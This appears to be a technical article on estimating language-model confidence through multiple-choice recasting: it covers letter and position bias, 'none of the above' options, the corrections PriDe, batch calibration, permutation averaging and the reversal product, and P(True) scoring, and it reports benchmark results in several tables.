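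If a model writes a list of candidates and later chooses from it, favoring the same letter in both steps can make its letter probabilities look more informative than they are. Suppose it lists four candidates, puts its best answer at A half of the time, and also picks A whenever it is unsure. If its best answers are right, half of its guesses would be right instead of a quarter. Tang and colleagues studied complete exam questions, so lists of candidate answers may show a different pattern. Whatever the pattern, shuffling the candidates after the model has written them removes the link between an answer's position and its quality, and takes almost no extra computation.

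### "None of the above"

When every candidate is wrong, replacing some of them with other wrong candidates does not help. One response is to add "none of the above", much as the robot-planning system KnowNo adds "an option not listed here".

In principle, the extra option provides a weight to compare the others against. Suppose we add it to each of the three lists above with a fixed weight of 0.2.

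| List | Best answer's score | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong answer | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Right answer, paraphrase, wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Three wrong answers | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The probability of "none of the above" now separates the third list from the other two. The paraphrase lowers this probability slightly, which does no harm. But the calculation assumes that a model gives every answer a low weight when none is right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-8B. When the model judged answers separately, its total confidence in the rival answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

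Kadavath and colleagues found early on that models handle "none of the above" badly. They replaced the last option of each MMLU question with it, which made it the right answer whenever the original last option had been right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help. A bias against the letter D can't explain this, because calibration for D was much better when D was an ordinary answer.

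Ren and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. They added "none of the above" to the sampled answers but used its probability only as a measure of doubt, so the system still gave the best of the sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, this raised AUROC from 53.2% to 72.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 58%.

These findings are compatible because probabilities can rank answers by doubt without being accurate. Suppose a model gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.15 whenever all the candidates are wrong and 0.05 whenever one is right. If the model picks the most probable option, it would never choose "none of the above", and the probability of that option would be badly calibrated. But that probability would still perfectly separate lists that contain a right answer from lists that don't.

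On the TL;DR summaries, however, the same change raised AUROC only from 46.7% to 49.5%, which is no better than chance. One likely reason is that "none of the above" has no clear meaning for summaries. The prompt asked for the most concise and comprehensive summary, and one of the four is always the best, even if all of them are poor. With a factual question, it is clearer when every option should be rejected.

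None of Ren and colleagues' methods reached an AUROC above 55.2% on the summaries. The result gives no reason to rely on the option outside factual questions, but because every method did poorly, it doesn't show that the option is useless there.

Even on factual questions, the probability of "none of the above" helps detect only one kind of error, a list with no right answer. If the list contains a right answer and the system picks a wrong one, that probability should be low, so the wrong answer would get a high confidence score.

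### Newer models and missing answers

Models have become better at detecting when the correct answer is missing, but strong ones still sometimes fail to. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), GPT-4o detected that no option was right in about 60% of cases and picked a wrong option in the rest.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions, letting them reason before they answered. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, the models did about as well as before. The losses were much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can work out a mathematical answer first and then see that it isn't listed.

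Averaged over the subjects, the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to the letter it chose was only 0.03 lower when "none of the above" had replaced the right answer. The model had reasoned first, so its letter probabilities were probably high in any case. Still, the small change suggests that the confidence score alone would have given little warning that the right answer was missing.

The wording of the option also mattered. When it was the right answer, GPT-4o-mini chose it 47.6% of the time if it read "None of the above" and 37.6% if it read "Answer not found". For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 32.3% and 13.4%.

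Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer right answers to wrong ones on questions that included "none of the above" as an option. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from choosing "none of the above" more often, whether or not it was right.

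Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested more recent models on 1,118 mathematics questions. They removed the right answer, left the other options in place, and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. The models could reason before answering. The table shows how often each model still picked a wrong option, both on all the questions and on those it had consistently answered correctly when the right answer was included.

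| Model | All questions | Questions it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the two columns are nearly the same for most models. Mathematics is also a favourable case. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, although it had answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly.

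A wrong choice lost one point and abstaining scored zero. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference, but telling the model that there might be no valid option had a larger effect. On questions it could answer, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 9.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned this possibility, and 31.2% of the time when it mentioned only the penalty. The higher rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgement. A right answer scored four points, so a model that assumed one was on the list would gain on average by choosing any option with more than a 20% chance of being right. In multiple-choice recasting, the prompt should therefore say that all the candidates may be wrong.

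Missing answers are also a problem for models that choose without reasoning first, as the basic recasting procedure requires. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models that made medical decisions directly, including language models scored by letter probabilities rescaled over the candidates. When they replaced the right answer with "none of the above" on 2,382 questions, most models had trouble recognising that it was missing. These included some of the most accurate models and some that rarely changed their answer when the options were reordered, so stability under reordering is a poor guide to whether a model will reject a list that lacks the right answer.

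A model can also abstain too often when the right answer is on the list. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave models questions about Arctic science, some with the right answer removed. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on only 1.1% of all questions. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 68.6% of all questions and on 63.0% of those whose right answer was listed. If half of the questions had no right answer listed, as the benchmark's calculation of chance performance assumes, Astra abstained on about 74% of them, so whether the right answer was listed had only a weak effect on how often it abstained.

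Printing a "none of these" option on the list makes models more willing to abstain, whether or not they should. When Eltahir and colleagues removed answers from their combined lists and allowed models to reply "none" without printing it as an option, Qwen3-32B still answered 99.3% of the questions whose answers were gone. With separate questions and the printed option, it answered 52.2% of them, but it also rejected 10.9% of the questions that could be answered, up from zero. All eleven models gave fewer wrong answers with the printed option, and ten wrongly abstained more often, although some of the change may come from the shorter lists used in the separate questions.

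A model that chooses the extra option isn't always uncertain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points, because three models often chose it on questions they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated words had a similar effect. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four lettered options changed little, so recasting questions as multiple choice may have less of this problem. However, sampling often produces lists of only two candidates, which are closer to true-or-false questions.

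The probability of "none of the above" therefore needs testing with the model, wording and kind of list that a system will use. A developer can take questions with known answers, remove every right candidate from half of the lists, and compare the probability of "none of the above" in the two halves. As a control, the developer can repeat the test with an unrelated phrase in place of that option. If the phrase's probability rises just as much when the right answers are missing, the wording of "none of the above" isn't what causes the rise.

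## Correcting for order and letter preference

A script can keep the order of the candidates from distorting the score in two main ways. It can ask the question in several orders and combine the results, or it can estimate how strongly the model favours each letter and divide that preference out. Asking the model to be fair doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that someone had shuffled the options and that it should consider them without bias. Its RStd on MMLU, which measures how much accuracy varies between letters, rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

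Researchers often call these corrections "calibration". *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that calibration methods for multiple-choice questions mainly aim to reduce preferences for labels and positions. A method can reduce these preferences without lowering expected calibration error (ECE), and vice versa.

### Averaging over several orders

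Permutation averaging works as follows:

1. List the n candidates in some order and read the letter probabilities.
2. Give each letter's probability to the answer it labels.
3. Repeat with the other orders, average the probabilities each answer received, and choose the answer with the highest average.

For n candidates, using every possible order takes n! calls to the model, which is 24 for four candidates and 120 for five. Rotating the list takes only n calls and still puts each answer at each letter once.

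In the question about Australia's capital, the content weights are 0.40 for Canberra, 0.35 for Sydney, 0.15 for Melbourne and 0.10 for Perth. The letter preferences from A to D are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Canberra scores 0.55 in the original order and 0.43, 0.37 and 0.23 in the other three rotations. The average is 0.39, close to its content weight of 0.40.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then converting back and rescaling, gives exactly 0.40. Logarithms turn the multiplication of content weight and letter preference into addition, and over a full set of rotations the letters add the same total to every answer. The correction is exact only where the multiplication rule holds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use log averaging in *AnyJev Technical Report*, for a system that reads decisions from letter probabilities.

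A third version counts one vote per order and needs no probabilities. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) takes a majority vote over ten random orders. But voting ignores how close each decision was, so the result can depend on the starting order. Canberra beats Sydney three votes to one across the four rotations of the original list, but loses three to one across the four rotations of the reversed list. Using the share of votes as the confidence would therefore give 0.75 to Canberra in the first case and to Sydney in the second, whereas averaging the probabilities gives Canberra 0.39 and the lead both times.

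Rotations change each answer's letter but leave most answers next to the same neighbours, so some order effects remain. *Bits or permutations* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. A rotation of the original list and a rotation of the reversed list led to different answers 42% of the time for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. After averaging over all four rotations of each list, the answers still differed on 19% and 15% of questions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in eleven models on two tasks with 20 options. Reversing the list changed 33% of answers on each task before averaging, and 14% and 18% after.

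Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the candidates alphabetically before rotating them. The same candidates then always produce the same prompts, so their original order can't matter. This makes results reproducible, but the alphabetical arrangement may still influence the answer, and reordering the input would no longer reveal this influence.

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first extra order. In Khan and colleagues' tests, adding a second order raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one, while using all four orders raised it by 5.3 and 3.8. Compressing the model can offset the extra calls. Storing the weights in 6 bits instead of 16 did not reduce accuracy, and two calls to the 6-bit model read about a fifth less data than one call to the original while scoring 4.1 points higher for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one.

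For long lists, Zhang and colleagues stop rotating once the leading answer is far enough ahead. On a question with 18 options, this took 7.3 rotations on average and gave the same answer as all 18 rotations on 98.7% of inputs. A stricter way of setting the threshold took 10.6 rotations. The rule is useful for choosing an answer, but the score at the stopping point will tend to be too high, because the script stops when the leading answer happens to look strong.

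### Dividing out the letter preference

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to get a similar benefit for little more than one call per question:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all n rotations.
2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Convert the averages back and rescale them to get the model's letter preference on that question.
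3. Average these preferences over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the average preference for that letter, and rescale.

With four options and a 5% sample, this correction takes an average of 1.15 calls per question and doesn't require knowing any right answers. Estimates from 2% and 20% of the questions were similar. An estimate from one subject area also worked in others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different.

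The second step works because every answer appears once at every letter, so content contributes equally to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages comes from the letter preference. In the Canberra example, this step recovers the letter preferences of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 exactly. Dividing by these numbers gives Canberra a score of 0.40 in any order.

The third step is the weak point because it replaces each question's own letter preference with an average. Suppose a question has the same content weights, but the model has no letter preference on it. Dividing by the example's average letter preference would lower Canberra at A from 0.40 to 0.26 and raise Sydney at B from 0.35 to 0.37. The correction would create a letter preference and make the system choose the wrong city.

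Batch calibration averages each letter's probability over a batch of questions in their ordinary order, then divides each question's letter probabilities by those averages, so it needs only one call per question. If the batch contained the Canberra question in all four rotations, the averages for A to D would be 0.38, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, and the corrected score for Canberra in the original order would be 0.41.

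This method assumes that right answers are spread fairly evenly across the letters. If they aren't, it treats a real pattern as a bias. Zhang and colleagues tested a partial version on 46,320 decisions. Adding it to rotation averaging lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 67.6% to 65.6% for Qwen3-32B. They warn that uneven answers can cause such losses, but didn't show that they did here. In multiple-choice recasting, a script that lists the most frequently sampled candidate first would probably make A right more often than D. Batch calibration would then discard useful information, so the script should shuffle the candidates.

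Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, instead divide by the share of about 200 other questions on which the model chose each letter. This can greatly exaggerate a letter preference, because a slight advantage can decide every close question. Over all 24 orders of the Canberra question, the model would choose A half the time, B a third, C a sixth and D never. The method would then have to divide by zero for D, although the underlying preference for D is 0.15.

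This can happen with real models, since Llama-2-7B chose D on 0.00% of ARC questions. Wei and colleagues tried the correction only on GPT-3.5, which used the four letters more evenly. The largest gain was on MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 12.8% to 22.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Multiplying an order by its reverse

Wei and colleagues had more consistent gains with another method, which Ok and colleagues call the reversal product:

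1. Ask the question once in the given order and once in reverse.
2. Multiply the two probabilities that each answer received.
3. Choose the answer with the largest product.

This takes two calls. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six benchmarks.

In the Canberra example, the reversal product gives the correct answer, because Canberra's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.29 have a larger product than Sydney's 0.30 and 0.34. But if the products are rescaled to add up to one, Canberra gets 0.55, the same inflated score it had in the original order. The product squares each content weight, which exaggerates the differences between the weights. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling lowers Canberra's score to 0.42, which is also the average of its two original scores.

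Taking the square root doesn't change which answer scores highest, and Wei and colleagues used the product only to choose an answer. As a confidence score, though, the product gets worse as the number of orders grows. The content supports a confidence of 0.40 in Canberra. Multiplying the probabilities from all four rotations would still select Canberra but raise its confidence to 0.62, and multiplying those from all 24 orders would raise it to 0.96. The extra orders contain no new evidence about Australia, but multiplying their probabilities counts each one as independent evidence.

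Reversal also removes only part of a letter preference. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so each answer's product includes the preferences for both letters in its pair. In the example, the preferences for A and D multiply to 0.06 and those for B and C to 0.05, which leaves a slight advantage for the outer letters. If a model favoured A and D equally over B and C, reversing the list would remove none of that preference.

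Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial letter preferences to real scores. A preference that declined from the front of the list to the back had no effect on the reversal product's answers, but reversal left a preference for the outer letters almost intact. PriDe removed most of each preference they tried. On average, reversal left about half of the variation between letters in the models' own preferences. With only two candidates, the original and reversed orders are a full set of rotations, so the whole preference cancels.

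The table gives the cost of each method with four options and the score it gives Canberra, starting from the original order.

| Method | Calls per question | Canberra's score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all orders | 24 | 0.39 |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 0.39 |
| Average of logarithms over rotations | 4 | 0.40 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| Batch calibration | 1 | 0.41 |
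| Average of an order and its reverse | 2 | 0.42 |
| Reversal product, rescaled | 2 | 0.55 |
| Reversal product with square root, rescaled | 2 | 0.42 |

The example follows the multiplication rule exactly, which favours PriDe and the average of logarithms. Real models follow it only approximately.

### How the corrections change answers

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe, a version of batch calibration and the reversal product on the same questions, using their open-weight models and benchmarks with at least three options. In the table, the accuracy range is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy when the right answers are at its best letter and when they are at its worst. A question is stably wrong if the model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation of the options.

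| Method | Accuracy range | Questions that stop / start flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in stably wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% / 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | 2.6% / 1.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9% / 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7% / 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
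| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 | 16.9% / 0.9% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product both greatly reduce the accuracy range, but in different ways. PriDe leaves the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many answers start flipping as stop. It mainly makes the flipping answers less concentrated on the favoured letters. The reversal product stops many answers from flipping. It also made comparisons between models more reliable. Reordering the options changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of pairs, both without a correction and with PriDe, but in 10.6% with the reversal product.

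The rise in stably wrong questions is the main drawback of the reversal product. About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer. Many of these had been right in some rotations and were now wrong in all of them, which is how the stably wrong share could rise by 6.2 points while accuracy also rose by 2.8 points.

In nine cases out of ten, the wrong answer was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders. The reversal product therefore seems to reveal the model's existing preference rather than introduce new mistakes. That is reasonable for a method that has to choose one answer. But disagreement between orders can be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, and the correction removes much of that disagreement. A system that uses the reversal product should record whether the two original answers agree before combining them.

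### What the corrections do to confidence

Averaging probabilities over rotations of the answer options has the best evidence about its effect on confidence scores. Khan and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC before and after averaging. The last model in the table is Qwen3-0.6B with its weights compressed to 3 bits, which damaged it so badly that it was practically guessing.

| Model | Orders | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
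|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 57.9% | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 91.4% | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 79.7% | 71.3% | 0.084 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3-bit | 1 | 76.7% | 25.4% | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3-bit | 4 | 31.4% | 26.0% | 0.054 | 0.518 |

Averaging greatly reduced ECE in the two undamaged models. Between two thirds and three quarters of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. The damaged model's ECE also fell, to 0.054, although its AUROC stayed close to chance.

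The AUROC gains of 3.4 and 1.9 points are better evidence that averaging made the scores more informative, though they are modest and Khan and colleagues give no margin of error. The gain was larger where the letter preference was stronger. A 4-bit version of the smaller model chose A 78% of the time, and averaging raised its AUROC from 0.560 to 0.658. Ren and colleagues had found no such gain for PaLM-2, whose score was near chance.

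A simpler score, the share of the four orders in which the model chose the final answer, worked nearly as well. Its AUROC was 0.705 for the smaller undamaged model and 0.795 for the larger one. It requires only the chosen letters, so developers could also use it with commercial models that don't provide probabilities. But it has only a few possible values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

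Averaging logarithms instead of probabilities seems to improve calibration much less. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 213 decisions with two to six options. ECE changed by no more than 0.016 in any of eight models, and it rose in two. For Qwen3-1.7B, ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.380, whereas Khan and colleagues found a drop from 0.240 to 0.084 when they averaged probabilities.

The questions and prompts differed, but the type of average may explain much of the gap. Suppose a question has two options, and an answer gets 0.99 in one order and 0.30 in the other. The average probability is 0.65, while averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives 0.87 because the more extreme score dominates. Averaging logarithms is better at removing a fixed letter preference, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. Averaging probabilities lowers confidence whenever the orders disagree, which happens to help overconfident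 models. Testing both averages on the same questions would show how much of the gap comes from the type of average.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. On the two 20-option tasks, Zhang and colleagues combined the average of logarithms with their version of batch calibration. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.2% on the first task and from 60.9% to 67.5% on the second. ECE fell only from 0.251 to 0.223 on the first and rose from 0.276 to 0.285 on the second. Adding temperature scaling, fitted on questions with known answers, lowered ECE to 0.088 and 0.099.

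Batch calibration can also improve calibration while reducing accuracy, so measuring calibration alone can hide the loss. In the test where it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by three points, it improved ECE from 0.049 to 0.042.

The main results for PriDe and the reversal product cover accuracy, flips and the balance between letters, but not ECE or AUROC, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues report that rotation averaging makes the probabilities much flatter and changes even some confident answers, while PriDe mostly changes low-confidence answers, usually to an option already in the top two. PriDe therefore probably does little to reduce overconfidence. It could improve AUROC by removing score differences caused only by the letters, but that needs testing.

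The reversal product without the square root is likely to increase overconfidence. Temperature scaling with T = 2 is the same as taking the square root, so a temperature fitted after the correction could undo the squaring. A temperature fitted to the original scores and then applied to the corrected ones would generally be wrong.

### Using the same label for every option

Another approach removes the letters. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) puts a dash in front of every option and has the model write out its chosen answer in full. A small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then finds the option most similar to the reply. This takes one reply per question and about 3% more computation than the ordinary format.

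To show what the letters contribute, one experiment used 1,000 questions and options made of random words, with one option per question marked as correct. Guessing would get 25%. In the ordinary format, with five worked examples in the prompt, some of the 13 models got more than 95% right by picking up the pattern of correct letters in the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to answer with the full text of an option, each model's median accuracy fell by between 12.5 and 52 percentage points, and several models came close to 25%.

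On real benchmarks, the new format cut the variance in accuracy between answer positions to about a third, with only a small loss of accuracy. Some of this improvement may not carry over to multiple-choice recasting, which normally uses no worked examples. When Nowak and colleagues moved the right answers to one position, they usually moved them in the worked examples too, which gave models a pattern to copy in the ordinary format.

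The bigger limitation is that this method leaves no letter probability to use as a confidence score. The similarity between the reply and the closest option measures how well the wording matches, not how likely the answer is to be right. Using the probability of the full answer would bring back the effects of length and wording that the letters were meant to avoid. A developer could instead ask the question several times and measure how often the answers agree, though this takes more calls.

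In *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025), Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.6% to 23.8% when the labels were removed and the options were also shuffled. Removing the labels alone gave 67.1%, and shuffling alone gave 64.6%. *SCOPE* concludes that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. But 23.8% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and neither change had much effect by itself, so a fault in the prompt or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation.

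SCOPE measures a model's position preference with prompts that have no meaningful content. Its correction then tends to put the right answer where the model is least likely to pick it by chance. This requires knowing the right answer, so the correction can make benchmarks fairer but can't be used for confidence estimates on new questions.

### Changing the model

Changing the model itself could remove the need for extra calls. One method in Jeong and colleagues' review trains a student model to ignore the order of the options by imitating a teacher. If the student learns the teacher's average probabilities, it can also learn when the teacher was unsure, but training it only on the teacher's final choices is likely to push its probabilities towards one.

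Other researchers edit the model's internals. Jeong and colleagues describe a method that removes the internal units responsible for the preference and adds an extra option to the list, while Ok and colleagues mention changes to attention heads and other components. These edits require access to the weights, and an edit that works for one model may not work for another, since even closely related models can favour different letters. Both papers describe how these methods affect which option the model selects, so they give little evidence about whether its confidence becomes more accurate.

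The most direct solution would be to stop the model from processing the options in sequence. A language model normally processes each option with the earlier ones as context, so the last option has more context than the first. Zhang and colleagues changed Qwen2.5-7B's attention so that each option could attend only to the question and itself, and gave every option the same starting position. Reordering the options then had almost no effect on the output, but accuracy on an 18-option task was only 4.2%, compared with 63.3% for rotation averaging and 5.6% for guessing. Blocking attention between the options reduced accuracy to 9.2% even when they kept their ordinary positions. A model trained with this kind of attention might be more accurate, but this one had learned to choose an option by comparing it with the others.

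## Scoring each answer separately

Blocking attention between the options made a model's choices immune to reordering but little better than guesses. A gentler way to keep the options apart is to give each one its own prompt, which needs no change to the model. The prompt contains the question and a single proposed answer:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Canberra

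Is this answer correct?
(A) True
(B) False

Letter:
```

The confidence score is the probability of "true", rescaled over the two letters:

P(True) = p(A) ÷ [p(A) + p(B)]

The prompt for Canberra stays the same whatever else the model sampled, so rival answers can't affect its score. A paraphrase on the list no longer takes probability away from it, and a wrong answer no longer scores well just because the others are worse. Two right answers can both score 0.9, and three wrong ones can all score 0.1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, reports that one developer describes choice questions as relative to their options and yes-or-no questions as absolute. Scoring answers separately takes one call per answer instead of one for the whole list.

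Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and found it well calibrated for their largest model on answers taken from benchmarks. On the model's own samples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved results on short answers, but helped less with code and long mathematical solutions. It also puts competing answers back in the prompt. When Ren and colleagues tried this with PaLM-2 Large on TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 73.8% to 68.8%.

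### The yes-or-no question is also a list

"True" and "false" are still lettered options in a fixed order, so a letter preference can still distort the score. Suppose the model would give "true" a probability of 0.60 based on content alone, and its letter preference is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Under the multiplication rule, P(True) is 0.69 when "true" is option A and 0.50 when it is option B.

This distorts the scores less than it does in a list of candidates, because "true" is always at A. To the extent that the rule holds, the preference multiplies the odds of every answer by 1.5, which changes ECE but not AUROC.

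The script must also decide which tokens to read, and researchers do this differently:

- Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" with and without a leading space.
- *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses only the most probable variant of each word.
- *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) takes the probability of the letter for "true" without dividing by the total for both letters.

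If two variants of "True" get 0.30 each and "False" gets 0.35, the first method gives 0.63 and the second gives 0.46. A threshold of 0.5 would accept "True" under the first method and reject it under the second.

Replacing the letters with "yes" and "no" leaves other preferences in place. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these separately in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others asked whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed either first or second. A further set replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang scored each preference from −1 to 1, where 1 is the strongest possible preference for "yes", the first option or an affirmative verdict.

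Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had the largest overall bias, −0.91, made up of a −0.70 pull towards the word "no" and a −0.21 pull towards the option printed second. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever label meant agreeing with the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Swapping the labels or their order can't remove this preference. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the pull may well be weaker on factual questions, especially those the model finds easy.

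The direction of the bias isn't predictable either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". It also cites Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which found a bias towards "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency to agree.

One remedy is to ask the opposite question as well. If a model gives 0.80 to "yes" when asked whether Canberra is right and 0.40 to "yes" when asked whether it is wrong, the two add up to 1.20, which shows a bias towards agreeing. Averaging 0.80 with 1 − 0.40 gives 0.70 and removes the bias if it is equal in both questions. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a total close to 1 is weaker evidence of no bias, because answers near 0 and 1 leave little room for a discrepancy. P(True) also depends on the rest of the prompt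 and rises when the conversation presents the answer as the model's own.

### Choosing from a list, then scoring the winner

Ren and colleagues thought that a list was better for comparing answers to one question and that P(True) was better for comparing answers across questions. Their hybrid method uses both:

1. Sample four answers, remove duplicates, and add "none of the above" to the list.
2. Ask the multiple-choice question and read the letter probabilities.
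3. Choose the sampled answer with the highest letter probability, ignoring "none of the above".
4. Ask the yes-or-no question about that answer alone.
5. Subtract the probability of "none of the above" in step 2 from the probability of "yes" in step 4.

If Canberra has a P(True) of 0.80 and "none of the above" got 0.05, the final score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. An answer with a P(True) of 0.10 scores −0.50 if "none of the above" got 0.60 on its list. Because scores can be negative, they can rank answers but aren't probabilities. The list's order can still affect which answer wins and how much is subtracted.

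The table gives accuracy first and AUROC second, both in per cent. The last score isn't available for GPT-3 because its interface returned too few token probabilities.

| Score | PaLM-2 Large, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 59.1 / 73.8 | 67.8 / 48.5 | 68.7 / 52.3 |
| P(True), other candidates shown | 59.0 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 51.4 | 70.2 / 55.2 |
| List chooses, P(True) scores | 58.3 / 73.8 | 72.2 / 51.7 | 70.7 / 52.2 |
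| Full hybrid | 58.1 / 75.3 | – | 70.8 / 52.1 |

On PaLM-2 Large, the plain multiple-choice score had an AUROC of 53.2%, so nearly all the improvement comes from asking about the answer separately. The full hybrid adds only 1.5 points, which is within the standard error of about 1.7 for 817 questions. Ren and colleagues also averaged accuracy over every possible abstention rate, and by that measure P(True) alone did as well as the hybrid (58.2% and 58.1%). P(True) alone therefore seems good enough for this model. For GPT-3, no version ranked answers much better than chance.

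Models also supplied the "correct" labels, and the labelling model for TL;DR, the less reliable of the two, agrees with human ratings only 71% of the time. Random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 50%. With equal numbers of good and bad summaries and 29% of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 60% would be measured as about 54%. Labelling errors could therefore be hiding a modest ability to rank summaries, but the TL;DR results give no evidence of one.

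The yes-or-no prompt for TruthfulQA also covers more than the labels do. Its criteria are whether an answer is factual, informative, unbiased and safe, while the labels cover only truthfulness. A true but uninformative answer could deserve a low score under this prompt, and that score would still count against the method.

In 2026, Phalod tested P(True) on five small open models, with answers chosen from benchmark options, and compared it with a confidence score based on the length-normalised likelihood of each option's text. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, since selecting answers by likelihood often produced ones that the same model would reject when asked directly.

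On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC varied with the prompt, from 0.548 with the default wording to 0.620 with wording that presented the task as an audit. P(True) can work very well, but a good result on one model or benchmark is little reason to expect the same on another.

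### When naming an answer makes it more believable

When a model scores one answer at a time, its scores for incompatible answers can add up to more than 100%, a problem that a list doesn't have. For example, a model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

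Victor Wang and Elias Stengel-Eskin use this example in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). They use the term suggestibility for a model's tendency to accept a claim more readily because it appears in the prompt, when the model knows little about the topic. Their evidence is that, as noted above, Qwen3-8B's total confidence in competing answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA.

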